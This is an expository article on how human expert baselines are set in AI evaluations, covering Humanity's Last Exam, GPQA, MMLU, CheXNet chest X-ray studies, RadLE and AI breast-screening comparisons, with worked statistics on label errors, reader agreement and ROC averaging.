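The best score Live Science listed as of 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In tests by Zhai and colleagues that month, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the original text-only questions and 48.2% on the revised ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.0% and 46.8%. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the top score is presumably higher now.

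Deep Think scores 42 points below the 90% expert figure. If specialists could answer 60% of the sound questions in their own field, they would score about 51% under the 85% ceiling, nearly level with Deep Think. If they could answer 95%, they would score about 80%, still far ahead. Nothing published rules out either case. The 90% figure probably overstates expert performance, since it is higher than the organisers' own audit suggests is possible, but nobody has reported the test needed to measure the error.

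The ceiling also applies to models, unless they have memorised the answer key, including its mistakes. This is possible because the questions have been public since early 2025, and a score above 85% would be a reason to suspect it. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect memorisation, but as of August 2025 Scale AI was not publishing any scores on that set.

### An expert score from a test, and one from an estimate

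Two older benchmarks have expert scores with a known origin. Rein and colleagues (2023) tested experts on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for a doctorate wrote the questions, and others in the same field then tried to answer them. These experts were right 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

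Rein and colleagues also give an adjusted expert score of 74%, which discounts clear mistakes that the experts recognised when they saw the official answer and the writer's explanation after answering. The adjusted score helps in judging the answer key, because an expert who admits a mistake is in effect confirming the official answer. It is too generous as a human baseline, however, because model scores get no such adjustment. A fair comparison uses the unadjusted score of 65%.

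The 65% expert score is too low a baseline for GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions on which AI companies usually report results. Rein and colleagues selected those questions largely because the experts had answered them correctly. For the same reason, those experts' own score on the subset would be too high, so a fair baseline needs new experts.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and its expert score of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary online workers, who scored 34.5%. For experts, they used the 95th-percentile score on the real exams that supplied some of the questions, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam. Where no such figure existed, they made what they called an educated guess.

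The 90% expert score on MMLU represents someone who does better than 19 out of 20 candidates in every subject, and no such person took the test. It is therefore higher than a typical professional would score, even in their own subject. When Scale AI introduced Humanity's Last Exam, it said that leading models now "reach or exceed human level performance" on MMLU and GPQA. That claim can be checked for GPQA against the scores of people who answered its questions, but MMLU's expert level was partly a guess, which probably favoured the humans.

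## Chest X-rays: when the correct answer is a radiologist's opinion

Reviewers could check many of the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. For most chest X-rays, the only check on one radiologist's reading is another's. A biopsy can confirm that a shadow is a tumour, but few patients have a biopsy, and no single test settles whether a hazy patch is pneumonia. When researchers compare AI with radiologists on such X-rays, they may only be measuring how often the AI and the radiologists agree with one another.

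### The CheXNet claim

In November 2017 a Stanford University group announced that its neural network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. Andrew Ng, who headed the group, wrote on Twitter that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists". Practical Patient Care reported radiologists' objection that doctors diagnose pneumonia from several kinds of evidence, of which the X-ray is only one.

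Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained the network CheXNet on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. A program, rather than radiologists, labeled the X-rays by searching the original written reports for keywords. It could give each X-ray any of 14 labels, including pneumonia.

For the test, four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 films. They had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one specialised in chest imaging. They saw a single frontal view and knew nothing about the patient. The team had no laboratory results or CT scans to check their labels against, so the same four radiologists' labels served as both the human baseline and the reference standard.

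In the first version of the paper, the team scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and scored the network against the majority vote of each possible group of three radiologists. The network gives a probability of pneumonia, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on where the team sets the cut-off. All four radiologists fell below the curve showing the network's sensitivity and specificity at different cut-offs, and the team concluded that the network matched or exceeded them.

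The final version of *CheXNet* (2017) uses F1 instead. For two readers, F1 is twice the number of films that both call positive, divided by the total number of positive calls the two make. It leaves out the films that both clear, which would otherwise dominate the result. The two invented readers in the first section, who each flagged 100 films and agreed on 60 of them, have an F1 of 0.60. The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387, and the network scored 0.435.

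So the best radiologist did slightly better than the network. In *Will the computer see you now*, Gichoya and Borstelmann identify that radiologist as the chest specialist. Their article summarises a January 2018 online discussion between the Stanford team and its critics. It credits the team with correcting an earlier scoring flaw that had disadvantaged the radiologists.

The network outscored the average radiologist by 0.051, a statistically significant lead (95% interval 0.005 to 0.084). But the team calculated that interval by resampling the films but not the four radiologists. If the four are treated as a sample of their profession, the interval for the average radiologist's score runs from about 0.33 to 0.45, which includes the network's score. This second interval is rough because the radiologists' scores depend on one another.

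All of these scores are low. According to the paper, each radiologist's F1 is an average over four other sets of labels, three from colleagues and one from the network. Without the network, the radiologists' average F1 with one another is about 0.37. If two readers flag equally many films, an F1 of 0.37 means that each confirms only 37% of the other's pneumonia calls. The network agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with one another. The test cannot show whether it was more accurate than they were or only more typical, because nobody knew which patients had pneumonia.

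The test conditions probably lowered the human scores too. The paper cites evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. The missing patient history may have mattered less. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an experiment in which five experienced radiologists read plain films without clinical information, then read them again with it five months later. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

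### What was wrong with the labels

The radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, checked 50 films for each label in ChestX-ray14 to see whether the finding was visible. Under a permissive rule, a label counted as correct if the film could plausibly show the finding. A second rule was closer to what a radiologist would report. The table compares the share of labels judged correct with the estimate published by the dataset's creators, who tested their program on a different set of films.

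| Label | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule | Makers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

Many of the errors came from using reports as labels. "Emphysema" usually means damaged lungs, but it can also mean air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the films with that label showed air under the skin. Radiologists also write reports to answer a colleague's question, so they leave things out. Gichoya and Borstelmann give the example of an intensive-care film reported as "stable lines and tubes", which a program might label as having no findings.

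A model can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels. Of the films correctly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, 80% also showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for it. A model could score well by detecting drains, but it would then be of little use for untreated patients.

Oakden-Rayner's check is the opinion of one radiologist, and with 50 films the 60% for pneumonia has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. It also covers only films that had the pneumonia label, so it cannot show how many cases the program missed. Oakden-Rayner adds that pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, three separate labels in the collection, can rarely be told apart on a film without clinical information.

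Rajpurkar replied that most of these concerns do not apply to CheXNet's main result, because Stanford radiologists had labelled the test films themselves. His co-author Jeremy Irvin added that the result showed a network can learn something useful from noisy labels. Rajpurkar's reply is sound for the comparison with radiologists, but it does not cover the paper's other claim, that the network beat earlier systems on all 14 findings, because the team measured that against labels taken from reports. Oakden-Rayner warns that a model scores better on such a test by reproducing the faulty labels. The reply also does not address the radiologists' low agreement, which makes their labels a weak reference standard even though they looked at the films.

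### How often radiologists disagree

Studies of disagreement on chest films go back to the 1940s. Brady lists a 1949 report in which observers differed on 10–20% of films from patients with suspected tuberculosis. According to *Let us talk about mistakes*, L. H. Garland's 1959 study of 5,000 chest films found that different readers disagreed on 30%, and that the same reader contradicted their own earlier reading on 21%. Brady also cites a 1999 study of emergency-department X-rays of all kinds, in which two observers had major disagreements on 5–9%.

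*Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* compares emergency physicians' readings with those of the radiologists who read the same films later. The two groups agreed on 91.5% of 7,261 chest films. Across all parts of the body, about three-quarters of the discrepancies required no action, and 2% were major. The disagreement rate therefore depends heavily on which discrepancies are counted.

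Radiologists do not always agree with themselves either. In a 2010 study that Brady describes, three specialists reread 60 abdominal CT scans. Their new readings had major discrepancies with 26% of their colleagues' earlier reports and 32% of their own. A human baseline that takes one reading from each person would therefore give a somewhat different score if the same people read the images again.

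### Where the 3–5% and 30% error rates come from

Writers on radiology often give an average error rate of either 3–5% in day-to-day work or 30% in retrospective studies. Brady's review cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin for both figures. The 30% figure matches Garland's result and may come from it, although *Let us talk about mistakes* describes that result as a discrepancy between readers, which is different from an error rate.

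The two rates can describe the same radiologist. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 100 of the films are abnormal. The radiologist misses 30 of the abnormal films and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 normal ones, or 9 films. That is 39 errors in 1,000 reports, or 3.9%. Somebody who checks only the reports on the abnormal films will find 30 errors in 100, or 30%. The overall rate is lower because most films in daily work are normal and easy to report correctly.

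Hindsight widens the gap between the retrospective and daily error rates. Retrospective studies often start with patients known to have cancer and look for it on their earlier films. A reviewer who knows where the tumour appeared will see faint signs that nobody could reasonably have reported. In one study of old mammograms (breast X-rays), reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did. The daily rate is probably too low, because it can only include mistakes that somebody noticed.

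Quoting the wrong rate can therefore make an AI system look better or worse than radiologists. If a system performed exactly like the radiologist in the example, a company could compare its 3.9% error rate on all films with the "30%" for radiologists, whose error rate would then look nearly eight times as high. A critic could make the same system look much worse than radiologists by comparing its 30% miss rate on abnormal films with their "3–5%". The comparison is usable only if both rates are measured on the same films, with the same mix of normal and abnormal.

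### How a faulty reference standard changes the result

Suppose a reader is wrong with probability e on a yes-or-no finding, the reference standard is wrong with probability r, and their mistakes are unrelated. The reader departs from the reference when exactly one of them is wrong. The reader alone is wrong with probability e(1 − r), and the reference alone with probability r(1 − e). If both are wrong they agree, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Therefore:

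observed error rate = e(1 − r) + r(1 − e) = e + r − 2er

For the doctor in the first section, with e = 5% and r = 10%, this gives 5 + 10 − 1 = 14%.

The formula can also be used to estimate how often readers are wrong from how often they disagree. Two readers who each make mistakes at a rate e, independently of each other, disagree at a rate of 2e − 2e². If this were true of Garland's readers, their 30% disagreement would mean that each was wrong on about 18% of films. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the error rate would be higher, because shared mistakes do not show up as disagreement.

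If a fraction r of the reference labels are wrong, r is below 50%, and readers' mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, the readers' ranking stays correct but the differences between their scores shrink. Each point of true error adds only (1 − 2r) points of observed error. With r = 10%, a true difference of 5 points between a model and a doctor shrinks to 4. With r = 30%, it shrinks to 2, which a test on a few hundred films would probably miss. A study might then report that the AI is "comparable" to doctors when the labels were too inaccurate to show the difference.

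Errors in the reference standard can lower measured sensitivity much more than overall accuracy. If 100 of 1,000 films show pneumonia and the reference standard is wrong on 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, it will label 180 films positive, of which 90 are real cases and 90 are false alarms. A perfect reader flags all 100 real cases but matches only 90 of the 180 positive labels, which gives a measured sensitivity of 50% and an F1 of 0.64. Low scores like those in the CheXNet test can therefore come from errors in the labels as well as from the readers' mistakes.

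The order can reverse when a model makes the same mistakes as the reference standard. If c is the share of films on which both are wrong, the observed error rate is e + r − 2c. The table applies this to a reference standard that is wrong on 10% of films:

| Reader | True error rate | Films where reader and reference are both wrong | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, unrelated mistakes | 5% | 0.5% | 14% |
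| Model, unrelated mistakes | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| Model that shares half the reference's mistakes | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Model that copies every mistake | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The model is wrong twice as often as the doctor in every row, but it scores higher in the last two. It overtakes the doctor once it shares more than three in ten of the reference's mistakes. A model can easily pass that level if its training and test labels come from the same program. For example, a model that had learned to call air under the skin "emphysema" would gain points on the ChestX-ray14 labels, while a radiologist who knew better would lose points.

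CheXNet's comparison with radiologists was less exposed to this problem because its training labels came from reports at one institution and its test labels came from radiologists at another. Human baselines can have the same problem. If the baseline radiologists trained at the same hospital as the reference panel, they may share its habits, including its mistakes, and so look better than they are.

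### Votes, discussion and later evidence

The cheapest repair is to ask more people and take a majority vote. If three readers are each wrong on 10% of films and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

A model that reproduced this majority perfectly would also be wrong on 2.8% of films, so it would be more accurate than any one of the three. But the same labels could never show that a model is better than the panel, because the panel's vote counts as correct by definition.

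This may explain the CheXNet result. Two readers who each err on 10% of films disagree with each other on 18%, but each disagrees with the majority of three other such readers on only about 12%. A network that had learned something like the average habits of many radiologists would therefore agree with each Stanford radiologist more than they agreed with one another. It might not be more accurate, however, because if most radiologists miss the same faint pneumonias, the network would miss them too.

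Real readers share some mistakes, which makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose every reader misreads the same 5% of films and makes independent mistakes on the rest, for an overall error rate of 10% each. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of films, about twice the rate if all mistakes were independent. Adding readers cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

Radiologists also score better against a majority vote that includes their own. In the ideal case, a panel member disagrees with the majority on 9% of films, while an equally good outsider disagrees on 12%. The first CheXNet paper avoided this by leaving each radiologist out of the vote used to score them. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) had five radiologists set the reference standard for 500 chest X-ray studies and three others, who had no say in that standard, supply the human baseline. On three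 of the five findings compared, the best model did better than all three baseline radiologists, though a sample that small doesn't establish much about the profession.

Adjudication can match the accuracy of a majority vote with fewer readings. Two readers with 10% error agree on 82% of films and are wrong together on 1%. If a third reader with the same error rate settles the other 18%, that adds errors on 1.8% of all films, for a total of 2.8%. A majority vote of three readers has the same error rate but needs a third reading of every film. The calculation assumes that the third reader ignores the first two opinions, and an adjudicator who sees them may not.

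Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* used a panel's adjudicated labels as the reference standard and four separate radiologists as the baseline. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021) compared single readers, majority votes and panel discussion on 1,100 chest films, each reviewed by six radiologists, to find which method gave the most agreement and the most reproducible labels. Those properties are useful but don't guarantee correct labels, since a panel that always defers to its most senior member would have them too. Discussion can correct an oversight, as when one reader points out a fracture the others missed, but it can also spread one reader's mistake to the whole panel.

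Only evidence from outside the film can show whether the panel is right. A CT scan shows small tumours that a plain film hides, and follow-up reveals which patients turned out to have cancer. Brady lists a 1999 study in which radiologists had missed 19% of lung cancers on chest films. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 mm, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. A vote among readers of the original films could not have produced the 19% figure, because a film with a tumour that every reader missed would have counted as normal.

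Such evidence is slow to collect and has gaps. Doctors mostly order CT scans for patients who already look ill or whose films look suspicious, so a test set made only of patients with scans leaves out many ordinary cases. A tumour found two years later may not have been visible on the first film. Checking against CT also tests readers on what is in the patient's chest rather than what a good radiologist would see on the film, so even the best reader of plain films will miss some cases. This does little harm when comparing AI with people, because both face the same limit.

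If only opinions are available, researchers can at least report results separately for films on which the panel agreed and films on which it split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with the CheXpert films in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. They treated each of 12 findings as a yes-or-no question and compared the three baseline radiologists with general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. When all five reference radiologists agreed, the baseline radiologists matched them 95% of the time. When the panel split three to two, the baseline radiologists matched the majority only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

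Pooling all the films hid large differences between the radiologists and the models. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists had an overall F1 of 0.68 and Gemini 3 had 0.66, but the radiologists led by 0.35 on the films where the panel was unanimous. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the radiologists led Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 by more than 0.22 on the unanimous films, but the models were slightly ahead on the films where the panel was split. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results by how much the panel agreed, especially when overall scores fall below 80%.

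A drawback of their method is that the films a panel agrees on are presumably also the easiest. Radiologists may most want help with films that a panel would disagree on, and the method cannot show whether the model or the radiologist is right about those.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent tests of general-purpose models have very small human baselines, or use a pass mark instead. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a test that compared seven models with two senior radiologists on quiz questions from a large radiology conference.

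The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a company's test of its radiology model on a mock version of the exam that certifies radiologists in the United Kingdom. In the older format, candidates had 35 minutes to read 30 plain films, about half of them normal, and needed 54 out of 60 points, or 27 correct answers at two points each. The newer format, used since 2025, awards up to five marks for each of 25 films. In the mock version of this format, all the films are abnormal, so it cannot show how often a model raises a false alarm on a healthy patient, which matters a great deal in daily work.

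A pass mark is the minimum score an examiner accepts, and practising radiologists might score above or below it on a given set of films. It is also set for the official exam, so if the mock films are easier, a model can pass with less skill than a real candidate needs. Giving the mock exam to a group of radiologists under the same time limit would allow a proper comparison.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from Ashoka University in India, does have a measured human baseline. For the first version, radiologists at several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 plain X-rays. They picked difficult cases with a single, unambiguous diagnosis visible in the image. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models then gave one diagnosis per case, and partly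 correct answers earned half a point. The board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

Leaving out ambiguous cases makes the reference standard more reliable, but it probably also raises the human score. A case qualified only if both selectors had come across the condition in the previous five years, so the test favours diagnoses that working radiologists know. The radiologists' 95% interval of 75–90% accounts for the small number of cases but not for the uncertainty from testing only four people. But the radiologists' 53-point lead over GPT-5 is too large for either problem to explain.

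The trainees' score is more doubtful, because 45% does not fit the paper's breakdowns. Trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on plain X-rays, which works out at 56% across the 50 cases. The breakdown by body system gives about 55%. For GPT-5, both breakdowns give its published 30%. Unless Datta and colleagues calculated the trainees' figures differently, at least one of those figures must be wrong.

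The discrepancy in the trainees' scores matters for a later claim. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, November 2025) reported that Google's new model had scored 51% and was the first general-purpose model to outperform the trainees. The model beat them by the equivalent of three cases if they scored 45%, but did not beat them if they scored 56%. It was still well below the radiologists' 83%, although the best model's score had risen by 21 points in about three months.

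The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models scored 758. These points depend on confidence as well as accuracy, so they don't show what share of diagnoses was right and can't be compared with the percentages from the first version. The best model earned 77% as many points as the radiologists on difficult cases chosen by radiologists. This doesn't show who would do better on a normal day's chest films, most of which are far easier.

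## Breast screening: radiologists in a test and in the clinic

Unlike most chest X-ray studies, breast screening studies can check readings against evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the image. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram every one to three years. Radiologists recall the women whose images look suspicious, and a biopsy can then show whether they have cancer. Many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found within a few years, either at the next screen or as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Researchers can score both the original radiologists and an AI system against these outcomes.

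### What biopsies and later diagnoses miss

Radiologists decide who goes on to have a biopsy, so the reference standard still favours their judgement. If the original readers overlook a small tumour and nobody diagnoses it during follow-up, the woman counts as healthy. An AI system that flags her mammogram is then marked wrong, and the readers who cleared her are marked right. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI system in Denmark caught fewer of the screen-detected cancers than the first readers did, but more of the interval cancers. Part of that pattern follows from the definitions, since a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the original radiologists recalled the woman.

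Longer follow-up reduces this bias towards the original readers, but it also brings in tumours that were not there at the time of the mammogram. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods are therefore hard to compare. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The radiologists sorted them into missed cancers, images with minimal signs and true negatives, so the sorting again relied on opinion.

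Some women never return after being screened. Counting them all as healthy hides some missed cancers, but leaving them out means the study no longer covers the whole screening population. Neither choice obviously favours AI or radiologists.

### Google's comparison in two countries

In 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, described a Google system that they said could surpass expert readers. They tested it on mammograms from two countries:

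| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the test set | 25,856 | 3,097 |
| Where and when | Two screening centres, 2012–2015 | One academic medical centre, 2001–2018 |
| Selection | Random 10% of women screened | All women who had a biopsy, and a random sample of the rest |
| Follow-up | 39 months | 27 months |
| Women with cancer | 414 (1.6%) | 686 (22%) |

Each country's follow-up period covers one screening interval plus three months. The team excluded women who had neither a cancer diagnosis nor a later screen.

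The human baseline was the decision radiologists had originally made in the clinic. The radiologists had an advantage because they could see earlier mammograms and the patient's history, while the AI was given only the latest mammogram. Some of the American radiologists may also have had three-dimensional images.

In the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI's specificity was 5.7 percentage points higher than the radiologists' and its sensitivity was 9.4 points higher (95% interval 4.5 to 13.9). In the United Kingdom, its specificity was 1.2 points higher than that of the first of the two readers. Its sensitivity was 2.7 points higher, but the interval ran from −3 to 8.5, so the AI may have missed more cancers than the first reader. The paper's abstract reports the 2.7 points as a reduction in missed cancers, without the interval.

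In British screening, a second radiologist also reads every mammogram, usually with access to the first opinion, and a third opinion settles disagreements. The AI was only "non-inferior" to this double reading, meaning that the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 5 points. McKinney and colleagues say that their system did not outperform it. They also report that 22.8% of the women recalled after double reading had cancer, as did one in 182 of those cleared. Those figures imply that double reading caught about 67% of the cancers and cleared about 96% of the healthy women.

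An AI system can detect more cancers than a single radiologist and still detect fewer than double reading. In a Danish cohort, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a sensitivity of 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for double reading, with nearly the same specificity. An AI system that caught 69% of the cancers would be about 5 points ahead of the first reader and about 5 points behind double reading, which is the service women actually receive. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, conclude that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems of countries such as Australia, Sweden and the UK. AI does not always beat single readers either. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*,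 an AI system set to the first reader's specificity caught 68.3% of cancers, compared with 68.6% for the first reader.

### The separate reader study

McKinney and colleagues also had an outside research organisation run a reader study. Six American radiologists read 500 mammograms from the US test set, with the patient's age, history and earlier images where these existed. They rated each case on the standard American scale of suspicion, from which the team calculated each radiologist's area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader would score 1. The AI had a higher AUC than all six radiologists and exceeded their average by 0.115 (95% interval 0.055 to 0.175).

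All six radiologists were qualified to read screening mammograms, but not all had specialist training in breast imaging, and McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised readers might have performed better. The panel was also small. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) could compare a commercial AI system with 1,258 trained readers because the British screening programme already tests its staff on sets of past cases.

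The choice of cases probably affected the scores too, in both directions. Of the 500 women, 125 had cancer, 125 had had a biopsy that found none, and 250 had had no biopsy. So a third of the women without cancer had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, far more than in ordinary screening. Like the exam questions that models had already failed, these women's images had already misled a radiologist, and they may well mislead other radiologists more than they mislead a machine. On the other hand, many of the 125 cancers were presumably in the set because a radiologist had spotted them, which favors the radiologists.

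### The dispute over code and data

The best-known published objection to the study was about whether others could check it. In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) criticized Google for not releasing its code and for leaving out details needed to rebuild the system. For example, the study did not give the learning rate, a basic training setting, for two of the system's three component networks. They accepted that the law restricts the sharing of patients' images, but argued that where images could not be shared, the team should at least release the model's predictions and the correct labels so that others could redo the statistics.

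McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) replied that releasing medical data widely changes the balance of risk and benefit for patients, that liability for medical AI remains unsettled, and that an attacker might use a released model to learn about the patients whose data trained it. These are reasonable grounds for withholding the images and the model, but much weaker grounds for withholding a table of which cases each anonymous radiologist recalled. A critic of the human baseline would need that table. When two other researchers later re-analysed the American radiologists' results, they apparently had to read the numbers off a published chart by eye.

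### The same radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Researchers who use reader studies assume that radiologists perform in a test roughly as they do at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) tested this assumption in *The "laboratory" effect*. Nine experienced radiologists each reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that all nine read. Both sets were enriched, meaning they had a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another in the clinic (p < 0.01).

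Remembering cases from the clinic should have helped the radiologists in the laboratory, so memory is unlikely to explain why they did worse there. A more plausible explanation is that mistakes on test cases don't harm anyone. Whatever the cause, a reader study with the same problem will understate radiologists' skill and make the AI look better by comparison, since the AI's performance doesn't depend on whether a patient is affected.

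The effect may not be universal. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between test results and clinical reporting, provided that the readers had the earlier images and were compared as a group, not individually. Google's six radiologists had earlier images where these existed, so the laboratory setting may have lowered their performance less than it otherwise would have.

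### What a high share of cancers does to readers

Reader studies enrich their test sets with cancer cases because a random sample of 500 women from the British data would include only about eight with cancer, too few to measure sensitivity. But radiologists who keep seeing cancers may start to expect them.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, two radiologists and a consensus discussion had caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three other radiologists then repeated the procedure on these mammograms, without being told how many cancers the set contained. They caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists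 gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women.

To separate readiness to recall from skill, suppose a reader forms some level of suspicion about each mammogram. Among healthy women these levels follow a bell curve, and among women with cancer they follow another of the same width, centred higher. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime") and measures skill. The reader recalls every woman whose mammogram raises suspicion above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cancers and causes more false alarms, but d' stays the same.

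A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, for every possible threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption its formula is:

sensitivity = Φ(d' + Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The formula also works backwards, so a sensitivity and a specificity together give d'. The Swedish study includes results from before the consensus discussion, when a flag from either radiologist counted, and results for an AI system working alone. The d' values below follow from its figures:

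| Who read the 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, original screening | 64% | 96% | 2.0 |
| Two radiologists, enriched study | 84% | 67% | 1.4 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 |

If the study radiologists had only lowered their threshold, their d' would have stayed near 2.0, but it fell to 1.4. Something else made them worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They had no earlier images or biopsy history, and they were different people from the original readers. The original readers also benefited from a reference standard that depended partly on their own recalls.

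The AI's d' is 0.2 above that of the radiologists at work and 0.8 above that of the radiologists in the study. A company with only the enriched study would therefore have reported a lead about four times as large for the same AI on the same images. The exact ratio depends on the bell-curve assumption and on a single set of readers, but using the study's radiologists as the baseline favours the AI.

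### Why averaging makes readers look worse

Researchers usually summarise a group of readers by averaging their sensitivities and, separately, their specificities. This can make an AI system look better than radiologists who are just as skilled.

Take two readers who both have a d' of 2. One is reluctant to recall and the other recalls freely:

| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
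| Reluctant reader | 2% | 48% |
| Free reader | 30% | 93% |
| Average of the two | 16% | 70% |
| The readers' own curve at 16% | 16% | 84% |

The averaged reader catches 70% of cancers at a false-positive rate of 16%. Either real reader would catch 84% if they moved their threshold to that rate. A model with the same d' of 2 as these readers would also catch 84%, and so would appear to beat the "average radiologist" by 14 points. The error arises because averaging the two readers gives the midpoint of a straight line between two points on the ROC curve, which lies below the curve because the curve bows upwards.

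The size of the gap depends on how far apart the readers' thresholds are. With false-positive rates of 5% and 10% instead of 2% and 30%, it shrinks to about one point. Gur and colleagues found that readers differed more in the laboratory than in the clinic, so averaging may understate their performance more in a reader study than it would in clinical data.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, point out that researchers who combine diagnostic studies solved this problem long ago. Their method can be used to fit one curve to the whole group of readers. Each reader's two-by-two table of right and wrong calls gives one point on the chart. A statistical model then estimates the curve that best describes the points, allowing for the link between sensitivity and specificity and for real differences between readers. Evaluators can compare this curve with the AI's at the same false-positive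 rate, or compare the areas under the two curves. The uncertainty around the pooled curve reflects the number of readers as well as the number of cases, whereas intervals around separate averages of sensitivity and specificity usually reflect only the number of cases.

Replacing the simple average with a pooled curve reverses the apparent result in one example. Esteva and colleagues compared an AI system with 22 dermatologists who decided whether skin lesions needed a biopsy. The average dermatologist fell below the AI's curve, but very few of the individual dermatologists did, and only about 4 of the 22 were worse than this average. The dermatologists' area under the pooled curve is 0.97 (95% interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the AI. For CheXNet, averaging made little difference, but the four radiologists' area under the pooled curve is 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83 that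 includes the network's 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer note that at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI used simple averages of some kind.

*Docs are ROCs* also re-analysed the American radiologists in Google's study. Their average sensitivity and specificity lay below the 95% interval of the pooled curve, and only a few radiologists, who had read a small share of the cases, did worse than that average. The AI's published lead of 9.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 5.7 in specificity is therefore probably too large, though the paper gives no corrected figure. The correction may be modest, because the false-positive rates of American breast radiologists are monitored, which tends to keep their thresholds close together. Google's reader study avoids the averaging error by fitting a curve to each of its six radiologists, but it is exposed to the laboratory effect.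 The AI did better than the radiologists in both the clinical comparison and the reader study, which is better evidence than either result alone.

If every reader has a false-positive rate between 5% and 12%, most of a pooled curve is extrapolated, and so is most of the area under it. It is safer to compare the AI with the readers within that range.

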